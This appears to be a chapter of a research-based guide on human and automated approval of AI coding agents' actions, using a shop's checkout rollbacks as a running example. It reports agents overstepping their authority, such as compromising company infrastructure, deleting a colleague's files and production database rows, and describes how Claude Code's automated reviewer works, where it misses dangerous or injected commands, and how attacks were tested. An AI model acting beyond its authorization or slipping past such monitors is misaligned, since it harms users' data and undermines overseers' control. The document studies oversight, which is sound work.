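Mistakes also have different consequences. Much research takes place in experiments that a company can discard, and a failed one mostly wastes time and computing power. Research can do more damage than that, as when OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own infrastructure while supposedly doing research. But a bad change to a store's checkout loses orders at once. A firm that handles card payments also needs documented approval for each production change, which most experiments at an AI company don't require.

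## Whether an approval is a real check

The online shop's register lists checkout rollbacks as the on-call engineer's decision, because the agent must wait for that engineer's approval. But if the engineer presses "approve" without understanding the proposal, the agent has effectively made the decision, and the shop's records would look the same either way.

### What a person needs in order to say no

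To refuse a bad action, a person needs information about it, time to consider it, the competence to see what is wrong and the power to stop it. Jarmak audits approval steps with a similar list from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues. That list also requires the person to intend to do the job.

An approval step may not be able to stop an action. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them. An audit then found that some scripts proceeded without approval when a component was missing, so the system could report that an approval step was in place while actions bypassed it.

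Approval requests often leave out information people need to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that uninformative requests contributed to the damage in 31 of 290 reports of damaged files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains. In 80 of the reports, users had switched on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of requests per session.

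*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 programmers used a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The programmers failed to resolve 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers resolved 57% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught a defect and 5.8 when they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect. They were reviewing finished code rather than approving a deployment, but the two tasks are much the same.

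### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026, Anthropic published a much larger experiment on approvals. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of Claude Code's automated reviewer on the same commands.

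People stopped 143 commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people stopped six that the reviewer had allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
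| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the person or the reviewer had been enough to block a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Having a person check every request would have stopped only six more commands than the reviewer alone. People stopped about 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

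People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, although Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when each tester would see the command. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session.

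Adding a person might help more when that person is an expert working on their own system. The testers had none of their own data at risk and little reason to know which files or servers mattered. An engineer who has run the shop's database for years may recognize its address in a command that would look harmless to a stranger. If such engineers caught half of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, the combined figure would rise to 94.5%. The one-half rate is hypothetical, and experts get tired too, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

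Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the reviewer refused safe commands in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. The developer Willison points out that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing code inside the project need no review. Most other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, go to a second model, which must judge what the action would do and whether the user authorized it. If the agent runs a script it wrote, the second model assesses the script's contents. A person may never see those contents if the approval request only names the file.

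The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the second model to make a bad decision, and it removed the output because attackers can hide instructions in it. Without this information, the second model may be unable to identify what a command refers to. For example, if an agent proposes canceling job 4127, the number alone doesn't show whose job it is.

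The reviewer clears most actions in a quick first pass and examines the rest in a slower second pass. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Organizations can also set rules that forbid particular actions or require a person's approval for them. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, these rules apply before the reviewer does.

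Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as an optional research preview for customers on the Team plan. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans, unless a user had already chosen another default. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Exceptions include organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data.

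Anthropic tested an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For instance, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history.

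### Actions that are wrong only because of who asked

The commands in the 1,053-tester experiment were clearly dangerous, but many harmful operations look ordinary and are wrong only because the user had no right to request them or did not intend them. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewers in three products on such cases. The 128 tasks included restarting services and deleting old files, and many of the requests were deliberately vague.

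In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The request covered only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the reviewer approved. Overall, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%), and OpenAI Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). These rates can't be used to rank the products fairly, because each reviewer judged its own agent's proposals.

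For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. No human or automated reviewer could have applied that rule without knowing it from another source. The user might have known it, which is a good reason to ask the user. But Yang and colleagues didn't test people on the same actions, so it's unclear how many users would have noticed the problem.

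When the researchers added a statement of which environment, owner and component the task covered, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. In 384 new runs with the statement included, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions. However, the statements were complete because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answer key. An engineer writing one in a hurry would probably leave something out.

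A reviewer can also approve actions that it has itself rated as poorly authorized. In one run with the statements included, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and it approved 16 of them. Its stated reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. An organization that wants its limits to hold should block any action that lacks authority, however mild it seems.

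### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode and ten in each did serious harm. If the software flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The software could flag more auto mode sessions if people gave that mode longer jobs that more often looked suspicious. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

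The users weren't a random sample. All had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and they had chosen their mode when auto mode was optional, so the two groups may have done different work. A model also graded the harm. The comparison shows that manual approval doesn't prevent serious accidents, but it's weak evidence that auto mode prevents more of them. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence of that because people and the reviewer judged the same commands.

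Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, which is a reason to want outside tests of the reviewer. Yang and colleagues' results are much less favorable than Anthropic's own.

### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for individual requests as a sign that many people click through them by reflex.

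The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is really checking requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. If 30 of 1,000 requests are bad, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97%, and so does one who rejects 30 at random. To tell the two apart, someone has to plant bad requests, as the vendor did.

Rejecting a plan also differs from rejecting a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to change a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and says what to alter. The 39% therefore presumably includes many small revisions unrelated to danger. People who ask for a plan may also care more about the task than people who don't.

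Even so, part of the gap probably reflects what people find easy to judge. A plan is in plain language and arrives while the user still has a clear idea of what they want. Developers also seem to watch more for work they didn't want than for damage. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent works. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

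Approving a plan is a useful check on whether the agent has understood the task. It's a weaker check on the commands the agent runs, because some of them may not be in the plan. In Claude Code, one of the options for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode, so the user may not see those commands before they run.

### Fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue sets in when people have answered so many requests that they stop reading them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it's wrong, and it can affect even the first request of the day. It may be one reason so many testers approved the dangerous command early in their sessions.

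In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents make both problems worse. Users have to follow a long stream of steps while doing their own work, and over time they may lose the skills needed to spot mistakes. The EU's AI Act calls for people who oversee high-risk systems to guard against automation bias, interpret the system's output and override it when necessary. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do this at every decision. Theirs is a position paper that relies heavily on studies of other kinds of automation, so the claim about lost skills is less certain for engineers who supervise agents.

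Developers' accounts support the claim about fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that's accurate, fatigue does less harm to the approvals that matter most, though people may overstate how careful they are.

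Developers who review code carefully don't seem to review commands with the same care. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code still often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much each person used agents, but it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

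Most research on human oversight of AI uses artificial tasks or is purely conceptual, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The paid testers also worked on artificial tasks. The surveys cover real work but record only what people say they do. Nobody seems to have published a test of engineers approving changes to production systems they know well, which is the kind of approval that matters most to an organization like the shop.

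### The case for keeping a person

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for human approval. In this experiment, 113 people with no software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who approved every action one by one stopped 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so they weren't approving everything automatically.

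A second group used a model that handled routine actions and passed the rest to them. The model passed on all seven unrequested actions, but people approved some of these and stopped 53.9%. Cutting the approval requests from 18 to ten didn't make people stricter, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the requests they saw described each consequence in plain language and concerned things most people understand. They were also selective. Of those asked to approve every action, 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, while only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport. The two experiments measured different things, since an unrequested phone call is very different from a dangerous command. Still, the result suggests people can be a useful check when they understand what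 they are approving and care about it.

Engineers who know their systems catch some dangerous actions too. Some of the 52 cases in Anthropic's test exist because an employee refused the action. Nobody knows how many similar actions other employees approved, but at least some of these refusals were real checks.

Another reason to keep people involved is that every customer relies on much the same automated reviewer, so an attacker who finds a way past it at one company can try it at another. In a test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, the reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Engineers make more mistakes than that, but their mistakes vary from person to person.

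Anthropic says that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Anthropic profits from fewer interruptions, so it has little commercial reason to say this, though the warning may protect it from blame when something goes wrong.

A company can reasonably let an automated reviewer handle small commands and reserve human approval for a few consequential ones. In Claude Code, it can do this with "ask" rules, which still prompt a person for approval in auto mode. The shop's engineers would then see a handful of requests a week, each with evidence attached, rather than dozens in an afternoon.

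### Testing an approval

The shop can test its approvals by planting bad proposals, much as Pistillo and colleagues suggest for AI companies. Under the shop's register, the agent may not roll back a release that included a database migration. The shop could put such a rollback in front of the engineer on call, with the usual evidence and no warning, and make sure nothing runs if the engineer approves it. It should include some sound proposals too, because otherwise an engineer who refuses everything would pass the test.

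Checking whether an approval step can stop an action requires a different test. Jarmak recommends rejecting a proposal, letting one time out and removing each component that the approval step depends on, all in a contained environment. If the rollback runs in any of these cases, the approval step can't be relied on to stop it, however carefully the engineer reads the proposal.

One drill is unlikely to be enough. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who had just seen a visible failure caught 12 of the next 24 hidden defects. When a correct task came in between, they caught one of 11. The samples are small, but alertness seems to fade quickly.

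If engineers approve the planted rollbacks, a clearer screen may not fix the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a redesigned display that helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The shop would need to repeat the test after any redesign instead of asking engineers whether they like it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and training them to recognize fatigue. The shop could test both changes the same way.

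The shop would do better to enforce the migration rule with software, which can check whether a release included a migration and block the rollback every time it did. The engineer can then concentrate on decisions that software can't easily make, such as whether to roll back the whole release or switch off one new feature.

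## How much evidence justifies removing an approval

The shop's register requires an engineer to approve every checkout rollback because the agent has no track record of rollbacks in production yet. Once it has one, the shop will have to decide whether that track record is good enough to let the agent act alone.

Microsoft advises customers of Azure SRE Agent to start in review mode and observe what the agent recommends for two to four weeks. When they find patterns they consistently approve, they should switch those triggers to autonomous mode. This rule is easy to follow, and it widens the agent's authority one kind of trigger at a time. But four weeks could bring 40 proposals or only two, and Microsoft doesn't say how many are enough to justify removing the approval.

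### Forty clean restarts

Suppose an agent proposes ten restarts a week, and all 40 restarts in a four-week trial go well. If each restart independently has probability p of going wrong, the probability of 40 clean restarts is (1 − p)^40. With a failure rate of 2%, this is 45%, so a clean trial would not be surprising. With a failure rate of about 7.2%, it is 5%, the usual statistical cutoff, so 7.2% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

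After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small medical studies, in which researchers may see no side effects simply because they treated few patients. Such studies can still rule out a high rate, but ruling out a rare failure takes many more trials. For example, seven patients without hearing loss are enough to conclude, with 90% confidence, that a treatment causes it in fewer than 31% of cases.

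| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 2 weeks |
| 40 | 7.2% | 4 weeks |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 6 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 58 years |

The agent's true rate of bad restarts may be far lower than the bound, which is only the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well. One bad restart among the 40 would raise the bound to 11.3%.

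### When the bound doesn't hold

The formula counts every trial as an independent case. If a team restarts the same leaking server five times in each of eight incidents, it has 40 restarts but closer to eight independent cases, for which the bound is 31%.

A test that Anthropic commissioned has a similar problem. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, hiding malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If an attack that fails once always fails, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the bound would be 4.1%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, so neither bound covers attacks designed for Opus 5.

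Conditions can also change, so forty restarts in a quiet month are weak evidence about the week of a big sale. Jarmak points out that a record collected under one model, set of prompts or surrounding software describes only that configuration, so the evidence has to be reassessed if any of them changes. The shop's register already ends each arrangement after six months, or sooner if the model changes. If bad releases call for about four rollbacks a month, the shop can collect at most 24 cases before its evidence expires. Even if all 24 are clean, the upper bound on the error rate is 11.7%, so the shop can't get near 1 in 10,000 this way.

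Jarmak concludes that for some actions, even a perfect local record can't justify removing approval, because failures are too rare and too serious. Those actions should always require human approval.

Evidence about one kind of work doesn't carry over to another either. Hundreds of clean restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace passwords and keys. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that evidence that an agent analyses well doesn't establish that it can act alone. The shop's agent might correctly identify every bad release and still roll back to the wrong version.

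### Approvals are not outcomes

Microsoft's rule relies on what people consistently approve, but people also approve bad actions. Suppose the shop's engineers catch 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's paid testers did, and one in ten of the agent's proposals is wrong. The engineers would still have a 58% chance of approving 40 proposals in a row. Forty straight approvals put an upper bound of 7.2% on the refusal rate, but because the engineers miss most errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 53%.

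PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes a "changeless approval rate" for the company's own coding agents, the share of their pull requests that a person approved without asking for revisions. The company acknowledges that this rate can't show how carefully anyone examined the changes. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, raise the same objection to their own measure, the share of outputs that a person corrects, and they too recommend planting errors.

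Approvals can also hide the reviewer's corrections. In an example from Jarmak, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent alone would have made a serious error every time. The record therefore needs to include edits. It also needs to include proposals that people refused or let expire, because a list of executed actions leaves out many of the failures.

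The outcome also needs a definition. The service may still be down after the restart command finishes, so a finished command doesn't prove the restart succeeded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The shop could ask the same about its restarts. If a lost order shows up only in the monthly accounts, a four-week trial may end before anyone notices it.

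### What one review is worth

The value of reviewing an action is the probability of an error, times the loss the error would cause, times the share of errors that the review catches. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment, and the other figures are illustrative.

Suppose one action in 10,000 causes a $500,000 loss, an expected loss of $50 per action. A review that catches 13.6% of errors saves $6.80 per action, and one that catches 89%, as the automated reviewer did, saves $44.50. If an engineer's time costs $2 a minute, human review at the 13.6% rate pays for itself when it takes less than 3.4 minutes. An engineer can read most proposals in that time, so even a weak human check can be worth having when there is no other.

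Human approval is worth much less when an automated reviewer already checks each action. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, people stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed. At that rate, adding a person saves another 28 cents per action, which pays for about eight seconds of an engineer's time. An expert who caught half of what the reviewer missed would save $2.75 per action, enough for just over a minute. Both catch rates may be lower for subtler mistakes.

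| Failure rate | Loss per failure | Saved per action by catching 13.6% | Saved per action by catching 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $500,000 | $680 | $4,450 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | $6.80 | $44.50 |
| 1 in 100 | $500 | $0.68 | $4.45 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | Under 1 cent | 4 cents |

Waiting for approval also costs money when something is broken. If a failing checkout loses the shop $300 a minute and the engineer takes five minutes to respond, the wait costs $1,500 before anyone has read the proposal. For urgent repairs, this delay can cost more than the mistakes the review prevents.

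### Making mistakes cheaper

The shop can't assume a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 because it has no way to establish that rate. But it can calculate the highest expected loss consistent with its record by multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate by the cost of a failure.

| Clean trials | Highest expected loss per action if a failure costs $500,000 | The same if a failure costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
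| 40 | $36,100 | $36 |
| 300 | $5,000 | $5 |
| 30,000 | $50 | 5 cents |

The shop could bring the figure down from $36,100 to $50 by running another 29,960 trials without a failure. Or it could make the action reversible, so that a mistake costs $500 of someone's time, in which case 40 trials would be enough. A delay before permanent deletion, such as Railway's 48 hours, can make deleting an unused volume reversible. A canary also limits the loss, though it may not undo it.

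The gain depends on the undo working. If it fails once in 100 attempts and the shop then loses the full $500,000, the average mistake costs about $5,500, and after 40 clean trials the expected loss could still be as high as $400 per action. The shop can rehearse the undo in staging as often as it likes, and 300 clean rehearsals would put the undo's failure rate below about 1%, provided staging closely resembles production.

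### A method that tolerates some errors

Zero failures is a strict standard, and for some work an organization can live with a few. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a statistical method for deciding which AI answers can go out without human review. One model writes an answer, and a second model scores it and suggests improvements, for up to a fixed number of rounds. The organization then chooses a release rule as follows:

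1. It sets a tolerable error rate, such as 5%, and lists possible rules, each combining a passing score with a maximum number of rounds.
2. Its experts judge a sample of answers that passed.
3. For each rule, an exact binomial test gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were 5%. A correction allows for testing many rules at once.
4. Among the rules that pass, the organization picks the one that releases the most answers. If none passes, people keep reviewing everything.

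With the settings Cho and Sun used, there is at least a 90% probability that the chosen rule meets the 5% limit. They tested the method on questions about financial reports, repeating the selection 30 times for each number of expert judgments. With 1,000 judgments, the AI could answer an average of 2.5% of questions without review, because no rule passed in 27 of the 30 repetitions. With 5,000 judgments, the average rose to 24.17%. The extra judgments gave the organization enough evidence to release more of the AI's answers, but they didn't make the AI more accurate, since about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong in both cases.

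Relying on the second model's confidence was much less safe. Releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 automated 76.9% of the questions, but 5.72% of those answers were wrong.

The method needs far more evidence when the AI's error rate is only just below the tolerance. In simulations with a tolerance of 10%, reaching the target level of automation took 600 judgments when the true error rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%. Cho and Sun prove that the number of judgments must grow with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and the tolerance, even for more flexible methods.

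Like the zero-failure bound, the guarantee holds only if the tasks are independent and the models stay the same. It also counts all errors equally. At ten restarts a week, a 5% error rate means one bad restart every two weeks. The shop might accept that, but nobody would accept the same error rate for deletions. Cho and Sun leave for future work the question of which actions need human approval.

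### Extending authority and withdrawing it

Bara's HAIF framework requires every delegation to be reversible, so that a team can return the work to a person "without friction or stigma". Returning rollbacks to the engineers prevents the agent's next mistake, but the shop also needs the agent's actions to be reversible so that it can repair mistakes already made.

Bara's framework lets teams demote an AI faster than they can promote it. A team moves up through the tiers after three, five and then eight work cycles, if errors stay below a threshold and none is critical. Any team member can demote the AI immediately without formal approval. The cycle counts are Bara's untested estimates and, like the periods Microsoft gives in weeks, they don't specify a number of cases.

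For the checkout rollback, the shop could combine these ideas in six steps. The amounts are again illustrative.

1. **Define the class.** It covers returning the checkout to the version that ran immediately before, and software blocks any release that included a database migration. Rollbacks of other services don't count as evidence.
2. **Record every proposal and its outcome.** The record includes refusals, edits and proposals that expired. A rollback succeeds if failed payments fall below 1% within ten minutes and no related fault appears in the next month.
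3. **Set a tolerable failure rate before the trial.** A needless rollback costs about $500. At 48 rollbacks a year, a 12% failure rate would cost about $2,900, while waiting five minutes for each approval costs $72,000. The shop can therefore accept 12%, which takes 24 clean cases to establish.
4. **Run the trial.** Engineers keep approving rollbacks for six months, and someone other than the agent judges the outcomes. The shop plants a few bad proposals to check the engineers' attention, and leaves these out of the 24.
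5. **Grant authority with limits.** The head of payments signs the change. The agent may perform one rollback a day on one service, and the permission expires after six months.
6. **State what withdraws it.** Approval returns after two needless rollbacks in a month, any failure to restore the previous version, a fault in the monitoring, or a change of model.

The 24 cases are enough to let the agent perform rollbacks without approval, because a wrong rollback does little harm and waiting for approval does a lot. They would never justify letting the agent delete customer records.

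An organization that removes an approval should keep the other checks. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring and automation software, recommends skipping only the wait for a person's approval. The software still collects evidence, checks permissions, verifies the result and keeps a record.

Opinions differ on who should withdraw authority. Weber and Taneja have software withdraw it automatically when quality falls, but require new evidence and a person's recorded authorization to restore it. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for monitoring coding agents, also demotes agents automatically, for instance when a new model does worse on replayed tests. At PagerDuty, engineering leaders would decide, partly because they may want to tighten limits before a major launch even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

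Automatic withdrawal is the better default for the shop because a false alarm usually leads to only a few extra approvals, while a slow decision could allow more damage. Leaders can still tighten the limits at any time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a cooling-off period to stop authority from switching back and forth, with the history stored where the agent can't supply or alter it.

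### What organizations do in practice

Few organizations that removed an approval have published how many cases they based the decision on, what failure rate they would tolerate and what outcomes they measured. Microsoft wrote in an earlier version of its documentation that most teams keep review as the default and automate only specific, trusted triggers, but it gave no figures. Jarmak found a practitioner who proposed widening an agent's authority once people approved about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but no measurements supported that threshold. An agent could meet it with 38 of 40 proposals approved unchanged, and the true rate of proposals needing changes could still be as high as 15%.

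PagerDuty has described one of the more careful plans, which sorts pull requests into 50 groups by ten kinds of work and five levels of impact. A group becomes eligible for automatic approval only after it has enough examples and reviewers have approved a high enough share of them without changes. In July 2026, the system was still collecting evidence and made no merge decisions. PagerDuty expects to lose its main source of evidence once automatic approval starts, because nobody approves a change that merges automatically. It plans to have people review a sample of those changes, and suggests returning a group to full review from time to time.

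*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar position in scientific computing. Its agents can freely read data and edit files in the user's own directories, but a person must approve every job they submit. The developers want evidence that an action works reliably without human correction before they relax this requirement.

Vercel has already removed reviews for low-risk changes. None of 671 such changes was reverted, which puts an upper bound of 0.45% on their revert rate. That bound is slightly above the 0.39% revert rate for changes that people reviewed, so the data can't show that skipping review was safer.

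Anthropic ran the largest published test before making auto mode the default. Because auto mode replaced human reviewers with software, Anthropic only had to show that the software caught at least as many dangerous commands as people did, and about 1,000 planted commands were more than enough. To justify having no reviewer by showing that an agent causes serious harm less than once in 10,000 actions, it would have needed about 30,000 actions without serious harm. An organization that finds human approval too slow will therefore usually find an automated reviewer easier to justify than no reviewer.

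## Whether limits loosen as trust accumulates

Loosening is a lasting increase in what an agent may do without approval. The shop's rollback trial would do this openly, removing an approval after 24 clean cases and a signature. Limits can also loosen without anyone deciding that they should, for instance when an engineer tired of prompts clicks "don't ask again".

Worries about loosening tend to mix three claims that need different evidence.

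| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People grant agents more autonomy over time | The settings of the same people or companies, recorded at several dates |
| They do so faster than the evidence warrants | Those settings, plus the agents' error rates and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
| The limits on consequential decisions move too | Separate records for deletions, migrations, access grants and changes to the pipeline's rules |

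Most published data is about how much autonomy people grant, and even that data mostly compares different people.

### New and experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study also examined Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.)

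Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. The Decoder was more skeptical, and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Interruptions are a much weaker check than approvals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt sets off about ten actions on average, so interrupting 9% of turns means roughly one interruption per 110 actions, and it may come after the damage is done. The reasons for interrupting are also mostly mundane. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

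#### The same curve with nobody changing

Comparing new users with experienced ones doesn't by itself show that anyone changed their behavior. Suppose 100 people sign up. Twenty auto-approve every session from the first day, and 80 never do. Many of the cautious users find the prompts tedious and leave. Only 27 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, along with 18 of the 20 auto-approvers. The auto-approve rate is then 20% among new users and 40% among experienced ones, though nobody changed a setting.

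The curve includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day for five months, and such people probably differed from the typical newcomer from the start. Their later sessions also used newer models than their first, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from the effect of better software. Because manual approval was the default, some of the rise may also come from people who always wanted to give the agent more independence but took a while to find the setting.

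Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would largely settle whether limits loosen as trust accumulates. Anthropic can link one user's sessions in Claude Code, so it could presumably publish that comparison.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more useful here because they follow one organization over time. Between August and December 2025, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This pattern is consistent with justified trust. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and a doubling could mean a rise from 45% to 90% or from 10% to 20%. The figures also don't show whether the corrections staff stopped making were needless or useful.

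### Rules that stay in the settings file

Anthropic later published data on users' settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

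Many of the rules allow more than they seem to. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because a Python script can delete files or call a cloud service. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a practically unlimited one. In the second, about 24% of all users did.

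A rule that lets an agent act without approval stays in the file until someone deletes it, so the share of users with such a rule can rise even if nobody becomes more trusting. Suppose that each week 2% of the users without a rule write one because they're in a hurry, and nobody removes one. After a year, 65% of those who started without a rule have one. The limits have loosened even without more trust, because agents can do more without approval than before.

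The share of sessions that start without checks doesn't accumulate in this way and would be a better measure of current behaviour, but Anthropic gave it for only one date, so it shows no trend. Anthropic also published these figures while promoting auto mode, and evidence that people were already evading prompts supported its case for the feature.

Comparisons over time have become even harder since August because auto mode is now the default for many users. A chart of unprompted actions would show a jump caused by Anthropic's change to the default.

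### Better models and different work

Limits should loosen somewhat as models improve. METR measures this improvement with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A company that set its limits in early 2025 and never revisited them is probably wasting its engineers' time.

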